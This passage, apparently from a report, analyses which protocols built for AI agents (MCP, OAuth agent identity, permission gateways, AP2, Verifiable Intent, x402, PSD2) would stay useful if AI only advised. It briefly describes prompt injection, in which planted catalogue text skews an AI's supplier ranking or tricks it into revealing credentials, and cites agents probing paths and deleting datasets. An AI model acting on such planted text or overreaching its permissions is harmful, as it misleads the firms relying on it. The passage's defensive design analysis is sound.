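Software can also reach a supplier by four routes that don't depend on MCP, and they fare differently under the caller test.

A product feed is a file in which a shop lists its goods, prices and stock for other companies' software to read. Shops supplied feeds to price-comparison sites long before AI agents existed. A feed contains only data, so it works the same way whatever program reads it. A fixed program could load the feed every morning and give an advice-only AI the relevant rows.

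Some websites publish a text index for language models, often under the name llms.txt. The Model Context Protocol's website has one that links to the site's pages and briefly describes each. People can read it too, and an advice-only AI could use it to find the right page.

Website functions for browser agents are newer. WebMCP would let a site offer its functions directly to an AI working in the browser. The developer guide OrchestKit lists it as a World Wide Web Consortium community draft dated February 2026. A supplier might, for example, offer a function that adds a part to the cart. If agents vanished, the cart would still work for human visitors, but the supplier would lose the work it had put into describing the cart to agents. Because the draft is so recent, little has probably been spent on it.

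The last route needs no new interface on the supplier's side, because the AI operates pages built for people by clicking buttons and filling in forms. O'Reilly (2025) examined 2,874 MCP servers and found that most of the popular ones can change things as well as read them. It also explains why developers accept such a clumsy method. An AI may have to go through several pages to find a fact that one direct request would return, but many services offer no usable interface or restrict access to it. The supplier's pages would still serve people if AI stopped using them. The software that drives the browser would not be needed if people did the clicking, although it could still collect prices for an advice-only AI. A fixed program can also click through a site, but it tends to fail when somebody moves a button.

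### Built for models, awkward for everyone else

The case against reuse is that an interface can accept any caller but be convenient only for a language model. Much of MCP is designed for a caller that reads prose and makes many small calls. Tool descriptions explain in sentences when to use each tool. The maintainers explain that baskets and similar objects have identifiers because the model can see an identifier and pass it from tool to tool. When a call fails, the server is meant to return advice that lets the model correct itself, such as that a departure date must be in the future.

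A fixed program can easily meet some of these requirements, such as storing a basket number, but errors are harder to handle. MCP has a flag for failed calls, `isError`, which a fixed program would naturally check. When Microsoft's researchers tested tools automatically, 5,983 results came back without the flag, and GPT-4.1, a language model, classified 3,536 of them (59 percent) as describing errors in their text. Some of these failures may have occurred only because the researchers had no accounts with the services, and GPT-4.1 may have misclassified other results. But a program that relied on the flag would have treated all 3,536 as successes. In the running example, it would record the part as ordered when the supplier had refused the order.

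An advice-only AI could read the tool's reply and tell the program what went wrong. The program would still need its own rules about when to retry, because if it retried whenever the AI said to, the firm would be rebuilding the agent.

The data that accompanied the search result above is also optional, so a supplier may return only the sentence, which a program can't reliably parse. Suppliers may change their list of tools at any time. An agent can read the new list and continue, but a program written to call `search_parts` stops working if the supplier renames that tool. Only 226 of the servers in Microsoft's survey declared the feature that warns callers of such changes.

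Some companies have gone further and designed tools and models to fit each other. Microsoft's researchers observe that the most capable agents came from developers who designed, trained and tested the two together, which makes the tools and models co-specialized assets in Teece's sense. They doubt that this strategy will keep working well as agents from different companies have to work together. Shared interfaces give up some performance so that everyone can use them, but they also benefit from tuning. Anthropic used an AI to rewrite the descriptions of defective tools and reported that tasks then took 40 percent less time. Better descriptions would not help a fixed program, but they would help an advice-only AI that chose its own searches.

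Support for long unattended runs is harder to classify. An extension called Tasks lets a server work in the background while the caller checks on progress. Amazon, which contributed it, presents it as a way to support long-running agents. An employee who buys one part and closes the window has no use for it, but a fixed program might need it if a supplier took two days to price a large order. The new way of handling questions also helps when a person is slow to answer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, developers commonly kept a paused program waiting while an operator thought. Now the server can end its reply with the question, and any copy of the server can resume when the answer arrives.

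People who act by hand fare worst. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools lists the steps and leaves the user to carry them out one by one. The model can't see what happened, so it guesses, and the user spends the time saved on coordinating and checking. Read-only tools would remove much of the guessing, since the model could look up, for example, whether a part was still in stock. The user would still have to carry out each step by hand unless the firm provided a screen with a button or a fixed program to do it.

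Either replacement would need results that ordinary software can interpret. A supplier could use MCP's existing fields to provide them, by returning data alongside the text and setting the error flag correctly. But a supplier whose callers are all language models has little reason to do so.

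## The specifications of identity and permission systems

A supplier that receives an order for one BRG-204 at 480 dollars needs proof that the sender is authorized to spend the firm's money, and credentials provide it. Much of the technology for issuing and checking credentials is older than AI agents, and companies and standards bodies are now extending it for agents. An advice-only AI might leave the extensions unused without affecting the older parts.

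### Borrowing a person's authority

OAuth, a widely used standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives an application its own limited pass to someone's account, so the person doesn't have to share their password. An application with the password could do anything the person could do until the person changed it. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012. The summary of the draft for version 2.1, in IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, refers to access for "an application" and does not mention AI.

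Suppose an employee wants the firm's purchasing application to use the supplier's ordering service. The exchange has six steps.

1. The application sends the employee's browser to the supplier's authorization server, the program that grants access. The request identifies the application and lists the permissions it needs, known as scopes, such as reading the catalogue and placing orders.
2. The employee logs in there, reads the list and approves it. The application never sees the password.
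3. The server sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code.
4. The application sends the code directly to the server, along with proof of its own identity. A thief who copied the code from the browser would lack that proof.
5. The server checks both and returns an access token.
6. The application attaches the token to each request, including the `place_order` call.

A token might contain these fields (the names are standard, the values are invented, and a few fields are missing):

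```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.supplier.example",
  "sub": "employee-117",
  "client_id": "purchasing-app",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "scope": "catalogue:read orders:create",
  "exp": 1791368100
}
```

The ordering service first verifies the server's signature on the token. It then checks that its own address appears in `aud`, that the expiry time in `exp` has not passed (here, 10:15 a.m. on 7 October 2026, written in seconds since 1970), and that the scope covers placing orders. After that it can apply its own rules about what employee 117 may buy.

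None of these fields shows whether a language model, an employee's click or a fixed program prompted the request. OAuth can even leave out the user, through an option called the client credentials grant. The program proves its own identity and receives a token in its own name, which would suit a fixed program that reorders parts at night.

An employee who orders by hand on the supplier's website needs only an ordinary login. But the AI that advises the employee may still need a token, because many suppliers show their real prices only to customers. That token would contain only `catalogue:read`. For this supplier, the firm could therefore turn its agent into an adviser by cancelling the old token and requesting one without `orders:create`. The permission system would still have some value after the switch because it would prevent the AI from placing orders.

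### A separate identity for the agent

Many people skip this exchange and give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common practice that leaves gaps in accountability, because a service may be unable to tell the agent from the person. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

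*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for doing this. Its six authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. The paper treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that has to identify itself to other programs. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which resembles a web address, such as `spiffe://firm.example/purchasing-agent`. The prefix comes from SPIFFE, a naming scheme that companies already use for ordinary software.

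Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a secret cryptographic key. These credentials should expire quickly and renew automatically after a check of the software and the machine it runs on. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys, which are long passwords for programs. Anyone who finds one can use it, often for years.

They also bar the language model from accessing any credentials, because text planted in a web page could trick it into revealing them. The ordinary code that sends the model's calls holds the credentials instead, so a firm that moved to a fixed program could leave them where they were. The firm would need to change the code that uses them to apply its rules to each proposal before acting on it.

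Agents may also pass work to one another. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a shipping agent to arrange delivery of the part. The carrier then needs to know who authorised the booking and which software is making it. OAuth has had a way to record this since 2020. A program exchanges its token for a new one that lists the parties in order:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-117",
  "act": {
    "sub": "shipping-agent",
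    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The employee's authority passed to the purchasing agent and then to the shipping agent, which is now acting. Each exchange should also narrow that authority, so that the shipping agent can book a van but cannot buy parts. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) sets out rules for this without adding new token fields.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed adding the agent to the consent screen, so that the employee would approve a particular agent as well as the application. According to the software vendor WorkOS, the resulting token would name the user, the application and the agent. The OAuth working group had not adopted the proposal when it expired in February 2026.

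A person who places the order needs no chain of delegation, while a fixed program needs a short one, from the firm or employee to the program. The identifier and the short-lived credential would work as well for the program as they did for the agent, since neither depends on a language model.

### Unfinished standards

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by one of Kasselman's co-authors, argues that the industry has the standards it needs but has failed to put them together. If that is right, little of the agent identity layer is specific to agents. This conclusion suits some of the draft's authors, who work for companies that sell products built on the existing standards, but it is also consistent with the token fields above, most of which predate agents.

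Commenters on NIST's post were less satisfied. One pointed out that after a person grants authority, an agent may switch tools, reach other data or hand the job on, so nobody can tell whether it is still doing what the person wanted, even though every permission is valid. A fixed program avoids most of this problem because it follows the same steps every time.

The standards bodies have not settled these matters. IETF drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless renewed. The IETF's workload identity group has adopted the plan by Kasselman and colleagues, and a working-group version replaced the original in September 2026. The credential format the plan relies on was still under final review in July, when its authors hoped to finish before the next IETF meeting, in San Francisco, according to meeting notes.

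NIST is at an earlier stage and is still collecting views on whether to build a demonstration. In February 2026, its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* sought public comment on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now links to a summary of the comments and an online resource hub.

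Firms that buy agent identity software now will probably have to replace some of it once the standards settle, so abandoning this part of the investment may cost them less than they paid for it.

### Signed requests from bots

Websites have a different problem, which is identifying automated visitors that never log in. A site can check a visitor's network address or the name its software gives, but anyone can fake the name, and companies that rent cloud computers share blocks of addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose identifying automated visitors by signatures instead. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and their proposal became an IETF working-group draft on 1 September.

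The bot's operator publishes a set of public keys at a web address and keeps the matching private keys secret. The bot signs each request with a private key and includes the address. The site fetches the public keys and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request was signed by someone holding a private key that matches one published at that address. The site can then recognise the same party next time, even if the operator has changed keys.

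Meunier and Major state that a valid signature gives no information about who operates the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Their protocol leaves out authorisation and delegation. Operators can also abandon an address with a bad record and start again at another. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise their bots.

Software doesn't have to be an AI that acts to sign its web requests. Meunier and Major's definition of an agent includes an ordinary browser or a simple download program controlled by another program, and the user may be a person or another system. A script that collects part prices every morning could sign its requests, and so could an advice-only AI that chose its own searches. Both would have reason to, because a site that blocks unknown bots would otherwise refuse to show them the prices. The signing system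 would go unused only if people did all the browsing.

### Checks for dealing with strangers

Two other schemes are for agents that deal with parties they don't know. ERC-8004 is a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three registries.

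The identity registry gives each agent a number and a transferable digital token, which points to a file stored elsewhere. The file lists the agent's services and how to reach them. The registry also records a payment address, which the owner can change only by proving control of the new address.

In the reputation registry, clients rate agents with a score and tags that describe what the score measures, such as uptime. The registry rejects ratings from an agent's own controllers. Clients can withdraw a rating but not erase it.

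The validation registry would hold verdicts from independent checkers, who might, for example, repeat the agent's work. As of 13 May 2026, the researchers had found no working copy on the main networks of the three blockchains they studied.

Anyone can evade the ban on rating oneself by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Scores for uptime and success rate are hard to compare, and a client can rate an agent without proving that it used it. The researchers conclude that the reputation registry cannot work as a sign of trustworthiness in its present form. They also found that most registered agents were placeholders.

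For the machine part, ERC-8004 would add little under any arrangement, because the firm already has a list of approved suppliers. In other cases, it could also serve advice-only AIs. The registration file describes services, and according to Xiong and colleagues' account, nothing in the design requires an agent to buy or sell anything, so a company could register an AI that only ranks suppliers for a fee.

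The card networks' checks depend much more on AI that acts. Banks have to verify who their customers are, and payment companies now want an equivalent for software, known as "know your agent". On 10 September 2026 the payments company Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced joint work on it. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* reports that their plan would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. The companies would share certification requirements and keep monitoring agents after certifying them, but each network would still make its own decisions.

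The work is at an early stage. According to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*, the companies will "explore" common principles, and the project covers payment systems in Singapore. Ant already has its own check, the Agent Trust Rating, which determines whether an agent is trustworthy and how much autonomy it gets, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*.

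Ant International (2026) explains the project by saying that agents are moving from making recommendations to completing purchases. If people went back to doing the buying, the networks could go back to checking the cardholder, and the agent checks would no longer be needed. A fixed program that pays unattended might still need the link to a responsible organisation, but it would not need a rating that sets its level of autonomy, because it has no discretion.

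### The order reaches the approval step

Identity establishes who is asking. A permission system determines what happens to the request, usually by sorting requests into those it allows, those it refers to a person and those it denies. The firm's rules might look like this:

| Request | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search any supplier's catalogue | Allow |
| Order from an approved supplier, up to 500 dollars | Allow |
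| Order above 500 dollars, or from any other supplier | Ask a manager |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Deny |

Security engineers divide the work between two components. The enforcing component, such as the firm's gateway, sits on the route that every request must take and can forward or stop each one. The deciding component holds the rules and returns a decision when the enforcing component queries it, but it never handles the order itself. A firm with ten gateways can then change the 500-dollar limit in one place. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has published a common format for these queries and decisions. Its Authorization API, also known as AuthZEN, reached version 1.0 in 2026 and should let a gateway from one company work with a deciding component from another.

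Suppose the agent asks to buy the part for 480 dollars. The gateway holds the call and sends the deciding component the identities of the agent and the employee, the action, the supplier and the price. The supplier is on the approved list and the price is under the limit, so the deciding component allows the order and the gateway forwards it.

If the part costs 620 dollars, the agent has to ask the manager. Kasselman and colleagues suggest an OpenID protocol that sends a notification to the manager's phone, so that the manager can approve or refuse without giving the agent any credentials. They insist that a click on "OK" in the agent's own window is not enough, and that the authorization server must issue a grant to confirm it. This would help with a weakness in the Model Context Protocol, where the answer to a confirmation question contains no proof that a person gave it. However, the notification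 protocol was not designed for software that needs permission halfway through a task.

After approval, several programs inside the supplier's system may handle the order. If they all passed the original token around, a thief who found the token in a log file could use it to place another order. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the original token for a transaction token, which covers one order at one price, so that nobody can change the price from 620 dollars to 6,200.

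The firm also keeps a log. At a minimum, the draft requires it to record:

- the agent, and the person or system it acted for
- the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision
- the time and a reference number for the transaction
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and the reason

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would also link these entries to the user's original intent. This link would matter less for a fixed program, since its code already shows what it was supposed to do.

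Agents that keep asking for access train people to click "allow" without reading, a well-known weakness of approval prompts. NIST compares these prompts to the login notifications that attackers send repeatedly until a tired user taps "approve". One remedy NIST mentions is approved "flight plans", in which the user approves a plan for the agent's actions. A fixed program should cause less of this fatigue because it never needs a new tool or data source partway through. It would ask the manager only about orders that fail the firm's own rules.

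The table applies the three arrangements to each part of these systems.

| Part | AI decides and acts | AI advises, a person acts | AI advises, a fixed program acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens | Needed | Only for reading private data | Needed |
| Separate identity for the software | Needed | Idle, unless the AI does its own searches | Needed |
| Chain of delegation | Needed if agents pass work on | Idle | Short |
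| Signed web requests | Useful | Useful if software collects prices | Useful |
| ERC-8004 registries | Useful with strangers | Mostly idle | Little use with approved suppliers |
| Know-your-agent checks | Needed where networks demand them | Idle | Partly useful |
| Rules and limits | Needed | Useful if employees order through the firm's system | Needed |
| Approval prompts | Needed | For orders above a limit | For exceptions |
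| Logs | Needed | Simpler | Needed |

The imaginary firm kept half the value of its identity and permission systems on the assumption that employees would place most of the orders. The specifications suggest it would keep more if a fixed program placed them, though not how much more. The firm might also save some money on the program, because the deciding component already contains the 500-dollar rule the program needs.

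### Restraining an agent or consulting an adviser

Advice-only AI arguably makes identity and permission systems redundant, because they exist to restrain AI that acts. NIST wants narrow permissions for agents partly because agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to their goals, sometimes deleting whole datasets in the process. An AI that can only rank offers can't execute such paths, so the firm wouldn't have to pay for software to block them.

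This is largely right when a person acts, although the adviser still needs limits on which private data it can read. It is less convincing when a fixed program acts. Somebody could break into the program or steal its credentials. A supplier could also plant text in its catalogue that misleads the AI into ranking that supplier first, and the program would then buy the wrong part while following its rules exactly. The 500-dollar limit and the list of approved suppliers keep that loss small, as they would with an agent.

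The opposite reading is that an adviser could serve as the deciding component. That component answers questions and other software acts on the answers, which is close to the definition of an advice-only AI. The existing proposals are compatible with this. Kasselman and colleagues allow a risk assessment to influence a decision, and an AI could supply that assessment. SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggested to NIST that an agent's request for more permission could go to a human approver or to another authorised agent. Project Navi, a small firm, proposed a design for software development with an untrusted agent, a broker and a separate program that has the power to act. None of these proposals was written with advice-only AI in mind, but Scientist AI's planned first use, as a guardrail on other systems, would be similar.

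An AI whose "allow" releases money, with no fixed rules above it, is an agent again. Kasselman and colleagues also expect a firm's rules to be open to review and to give consistent results, which is hard to promise for a language model. A firm could deal with both problems by letting the AI make the written rules stricter but never looser. If the AI found the 480-dollar order suspicious, it could send it to a manager, but it could not approve an order for 620 dollars. A faulty adviser could then cause delays and unnecessary prompts, but not purchases that the rules forbid.

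An adviser in this position is useful only for requests that pass through the gateway. Agents and fixed programs would send their requests that way, but employees who order by hand on the supplier's website would not. The firm would have to move those employees' purchases onto its own system before the AI could check them.

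## The specifications of payment systems

The 480-dollar order has passed the firm's rules, and the firm now has to pay the supplier. An employee paying by hand would type a card number into the supplier's website and click a button. The supplier's payment processor would send the details over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, and the bank would approve the charge. If the firm later complained that it had never agreed to the purchase, the bank could reverse the payment (a chargeback). The network's rules would then determine whether the supplier or the bank lost the money.

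Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to handle payments by AI agents, where no person clicks the button to pay. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the questions this leaves open: whether the user authorised the particular purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

The documentation also goes too far in claiming that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Streaming services charge stored cards every month and banks carry out standing orders without a click for each payment. In those cases, the customer has already fixed the payee and usually the amount. An agent may choose the shop, the item and the price, so the supplier needs evidence about those choices too. A fixed program that buys one named part from a list of approved suppliers falls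 somewhere between a standing order and such an agent.

### Card credentials for agents

Visa and Mastercard have kept the ordinary card payment and added evidence about the software that makes it.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps suppliers tell shopping agents from malicious bots. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, suppliers can recognise "Visa-approved AI agents" by the signatures on the agents' web requests. The protocol uses the same signature standard as Meunier and Major's proposal for bots, but adds a registry of agents that Visa has approved. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the supplier, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks each signature against the registry.

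Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* gives a sample request in which an agent browses a shop's catalogue for a particular Visa cardholder. The request's signature is valid for an hour and includes a nonce, a single-use value that lets the shop reject a copied request. Finextra's *The role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* explains that the agent may also pass on payment details, such as a one-time card token.

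The signature proves to the supplier that Visa has approved the agent. This exchange does not require the cardholder to be absent. If Visa approved it, an advice-only AI that did its own searches could sign the same catalogue request and leave out the payment details. If the firm disputed a payment, the signature would help show which agent was shopping, but would not by itself show which part the employee had asked for.

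Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, gives the agent a token to use instead of the card number. Card networks already used such tokens for payments by phone. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* adds that its "Agentic Tokens" allow controls on individual transactions.

In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, which records what the user asked for, and Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft at version 0.1, describes a chain of up to three signed records:

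1. The company that provides the card credential signs a record linking the employee to the card and to a key on the employee's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The employee's device signs a record of the purchase. If the employee has seen the final order, this record contains the exact order and lasts about 15 minutes. If the employee is delegating, it contains limits, such as 500 dollars at either of two suppliers, and the agent's public key. It then lasts between a day and 30 days.
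3. If the employee has delegated, the agent signs the final order with its own key. One part of this record goes to the card network and the other to the supplier, and both last about five minutes.

Once the agent's key appears in the second record, the design assumes that nobody is present. When the employee confirms the final order, neither of the two records contains an agent key, and the agent only forwards them. Ordinary code could do this just as well, so this version suits an AI that advises and a person who approves.

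The records prove to the supplier that the employee approved this order, or at least limits that cover it, and to the card network that the payment belongs to the same order. Software can enforce limits on the amount and the payee, but in the draft, descriptions such as brand and size are information only. If the employee asked for a bearing with a 20-millimetre bore, and the agent bought a 25-millimetre one from an approved supplier for 480 dollars, the purchase would pass every check on amount and payee.

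The draft leaves out dispute resolution, so it doesn't settle who pays for the wrong bearing. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026) that all parties could use the audit trail to resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". A clear record might well speed things up, but the card network's rules would still decide the outcome. The firm would probably struggle to call this payment unauthorised, because the employee signed the limits, so it would depend on the supplier's returns policy. If the agent had spent 620 dollars under a 500-dollar limit, the record would be evidence against whoever should have checked the limit.

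### Signed mandates

AP2 uses similar records, called mandates, but isn't tied to cards. A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised software to buy or pay. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the supplier receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the payment companies, including the one that holds the firm's card details, receive a payment mandate covering the money. Both mandates contain a code computed from the supplier's signed order, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, has taken over AP2's standardisation.

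If the employee is present, the purchase follows these steps, adapted from AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier signs an order for one BRG-204 at 480 dollars.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary code, such as a banking app.
3. The screen shows the order to the employee, who approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
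4. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier, who compares the mandate with the order and takes the payment.
6. The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The signature provides the proof of approval that the Model Context Protocol's confirmation question lacks. The strength of that proof depends on whose key made the signature. In one version of AP2, the user signs with their own credential. In another, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf, so the supplier has to trust that the company asked the user.

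An employee who won't be present signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a final order. Before signing, the payment half might look like this (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 50000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "supplier-12", "name": "Example Bearings" } ] },
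    { "type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "QpSy...", "y": "37HL..." } },
  "exp": 1791540900
}
```

The maximum is 500 dollars, written in cents. The `payment.reference` entry ties this mandate to the open checkout mandate, `cnf` holds the agent's public key, and `exp` sets the expiry time. (The documentation is still rough. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, yet one of its own examples gives 100.50.)

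AP2 stops relying on a person once the employee has signed the open mandates. At that point in the flow, "The User now leaves the session". When the agent later finds the part, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The supplier and the payment companies check that this key matches the one in the open mandates and that the order is within every limit. If the supplier can't verify a limit, it can return an error that brings the employee back to approve the order directly.

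The employee can set narrow limits. An open checkout mandate could allow only one bearing, from either of two interchangeable models, so a cart containing both would fail the check. A payment mandate can also permit repeat purchases, for example once a month, up to twelve times and within a total budget. With one supplier and one part, this is close to a standing order.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the use of planted text to mislead a language model, so it treats every model as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to cap the damage. In its sample purchase, an agent buys a 199-dollar pair of shoes under a 200-dollar limit. A misled agent could still choose the worst shop on the list, or try to use one open mandate for two orders. The specification forbids a second attempt until the agent has a receipt rejecting the first, and the documentation suggests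 having ordinary code check each final mandate before signing it.

When the firm disputes a payment, the mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what each company saw. Like Mastercard's draft, AP2 does not cover how disputes are resolved, but its designers hope the evidence will help the payment networks settle who is liable. PayPal, which plans to support the protocol, expects the user, the merchant or the card issuer to be accountable, and never the agent, but this does not settle which of the three would pay for a wrong bearing.

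### Paying for each request with x402

The third design drops the card and can do without an account at the seller. It uses a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually USDC, which is worth one US dollar. Its name, x402, comes from an error code that the web's designers reserved for "Payment Required" and that websites hardly ever used. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe the exchange, which for the machine part would go as follows:

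1. The purchasing software asks the supplier's server for the part.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, here 480 USDC to a particular address.
3. The software signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address, and sends it back.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles payments for the seller, submits the authorisation to a blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The blockchain moves the money, and the supplier ships the part.

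The authorisation fixes the payer, the payee, the amount and a period of validity, so the facilitator can't redirect the money or take more. It lets the seller and the blockchain verify that somebody with the payer's key agreed to the transfer. It doesn't identify who controls that key, or show that an employee wanted the part. Ling and colleagues point out that nothing on the blockchain marks who controls a payment. The number of x402 payments is therefore a poor measure of demand.

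If the supplier sends the wrong bearing, the firm is in a weaker position than if it had paid by card. The facilitator only relays the payment to the seller and never returns funds, so the firm would have to persuade the supplier to give a refund. AP2 can be combined with x402, and its documentation includes a sample purchase of this kind made while the user is absent. The mandates would give the firm better evidence, but there would still be no bank that could reverse the transfer.

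x402 makes more sense for the search before a purchase than for the purchase itself, and few firms would use it to buy a 480-dollar part. Suppose a data service charges a tenth of a cent each time a firm's software looks up a price. A thousand lookups cost one dollar, and the service doesn't need to open an account for the firm or send an invoice. By Ling and colleagues' figures, the network fee is roughly a quarter of a cent per payment, more than the lookup costs, so prices this low work only while facilitators are willing to cover the fee.

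No rule in the exchange forbids a person from signing at step 3. The assumption that nobody is present comes from the price, since an employee's time costs far more than a tenth of a cent. But a fixed program could sign as easily as an agent. It would need a maximum price per lookup, a list of approved sellers and a wallet holding, for example, 20 dollars, which would also be the most it could lose. An advice-only AI might then benefit from x402 without paying for anything itself, because the program could buy the data the AI needs to rank the offers.

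### People and fixed programs as buyers

The table compares how the designs work once the AI no longer pays.

| Design | Where it assumes nobody is present | A person approves each purchase | A fixed program pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Nowhere in the signed request | Useful if software does the browsing | Works if Visa approves the program |
| Verifiable Intent | Agent's key in the second record, and the third record | Two-record version works | Three-record version works with the program's key |
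| AP2 | Open mandates | Works, but an ordinary checkout can often replace it | Works, though the program may not need it |
| x402 | Payments too small to approve one by one | Impractical for tiny payments | Works within a price limit |

AP2's specification allows for a person to approve the final order, and its original roadmap included purchases with the user present in the first version. According to the specification, the supplier and the approval screen can often deal with each other directly in such purchases, as they do in any online purchase. A firm could therefore most easily do without the part of the protocol that best suits advice-only AI.

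The entry for fixed programs is harder to settle because of how AP2 defines an agent. A participant is "agentic" if a language model handles its messages or if it delegates any processing to one. AP2's designers consider standard web security sufficient between two participants that are not agentic. A program that reorders BRG-204 whenever stock runs low would not be agentic, so it would have little need for mandates.

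A program that buys whichever offer an advice-only AI ranks first would arguably be agentic, since a language model has done part of its work. The program already applies the firm's 500-dollar limit, but mandates would still be useful because the supplier can't see that limit or tell whether somebody has tampered with the program. An open mandate gives the supplier a signed copy of the limit to check against. Replacing the agent with this program would take little new code, because AP2 already requires ordinary code to carry out the checks and suggests that ordinary code guard the agent's key.

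The imaginary firm kept only 12.5 percent of the value of its payment credentials, on the assumption that a fixed program would place a few routine orders and employees would place the rest. Judging by these designs, the result depends almost entirely on that split. The firm could keep using most of what it had built for unattended payment if the program placed most of the orders, but it might use none of it if employees approved every order at an ordinary checkout.

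### Reading accounts and starting payments in EU law

European law already separates software that reads a bank account from software that moves money out of it. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect in 2018 and gave outside companies a right to connect to bank accounts with the customers' consent. An account information service gathers data, as when a budgeting app shows balances from several banks. A payment initiation service sends the customer's bank a payment order at the customer's request.

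The directive treats starting payments as riskier than reading accounts. A company that starts payments needs full authorisation from a regulator and at least 50,000 euros of initial capital. A company that only reads accounts must register and carry insurance, but needs no minimum capital. Banks can serve both kinds of company through the same interface, with different permissions.

For the machine part, an advice-only AI could use an account information service to check whether the firm can afford 480 dollars this week. A payment initiation service, which can consist entirely of ordinary code, could then pay the supplier. The directive also sets out who is liable if a customer denies having authorised a payment, which the agent protocols leave open. The bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day, and the initiation service must compensate the bank if the service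 was at fault.

PSD2 shows that lawmakers can regulate reading account data and making payments separately, even when both use the same connections. It is weaker evidence of how well read-only services do commercially, because a company can obtain both permissions. The law classifies a service by what it does, so it would treat an AI and a fixed program alike.

The law fits purchases made in the user's absence less well. PSD2 generally requires the payer's bank to verify the payer's identity for an online payment, in a way that ties the approval to a specific amount and payee. A final AP2 payment mandate names both. An open mandate may allow a range of amounts and several suppliers, and it isn't obvious that signing one would satisfy the rule. Mastercard does not claim that Verifiable Intent complies with PSD2. AP2 has an optional field that names the payment initiation service, and an open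 mandate can restrict the agent to approved services, but neither feature resolves whether signing an open mandate meets the identity check requirement.

### Whether the records are worth having without agents

Mastercard believes proof of intent has uses well beyond autonomous agents. Fourez says Verifiable Intent also covers purchases in which an agent assists a person, by confirming that the consumer was present and approved the cart. He expects it to work with other companies' wallets, devices and even payment networks. He also argues that a business delegates spending authority whenever it lets a system pay, including in payments between machines. By that argument, a fixed program that reorders parts needs the same proof as an agent.

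Some of the work that merchants do for agents also helps other customers. Mastercard recommends, as a basic check, that merchants make sure the buttons and links on their pages have names that software can read. Blind customers who use screen readers need those names too. PayPal has suggested that it could put mandates into the standard messages that already carry card payments, so that merchants would not need a separate system.

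The opposite view is that the added layers are worth adding only if agents do the buying, and much of the support for it comes from the sponsors' own documents. Fourez writes that for decades a tap or a click showed every party what the customer had chosen to buy. If people go back to clicking, the parties will have that signal again. Eight companies endorse Verifiable Intent alongside his article. Seven cite agents as the reason, and the eighth, the payment company Getnet, refers to new forms of "digital delegation". None mentions people shopping by hand, though this is only mild evidence because they were commenting on a product for agents.

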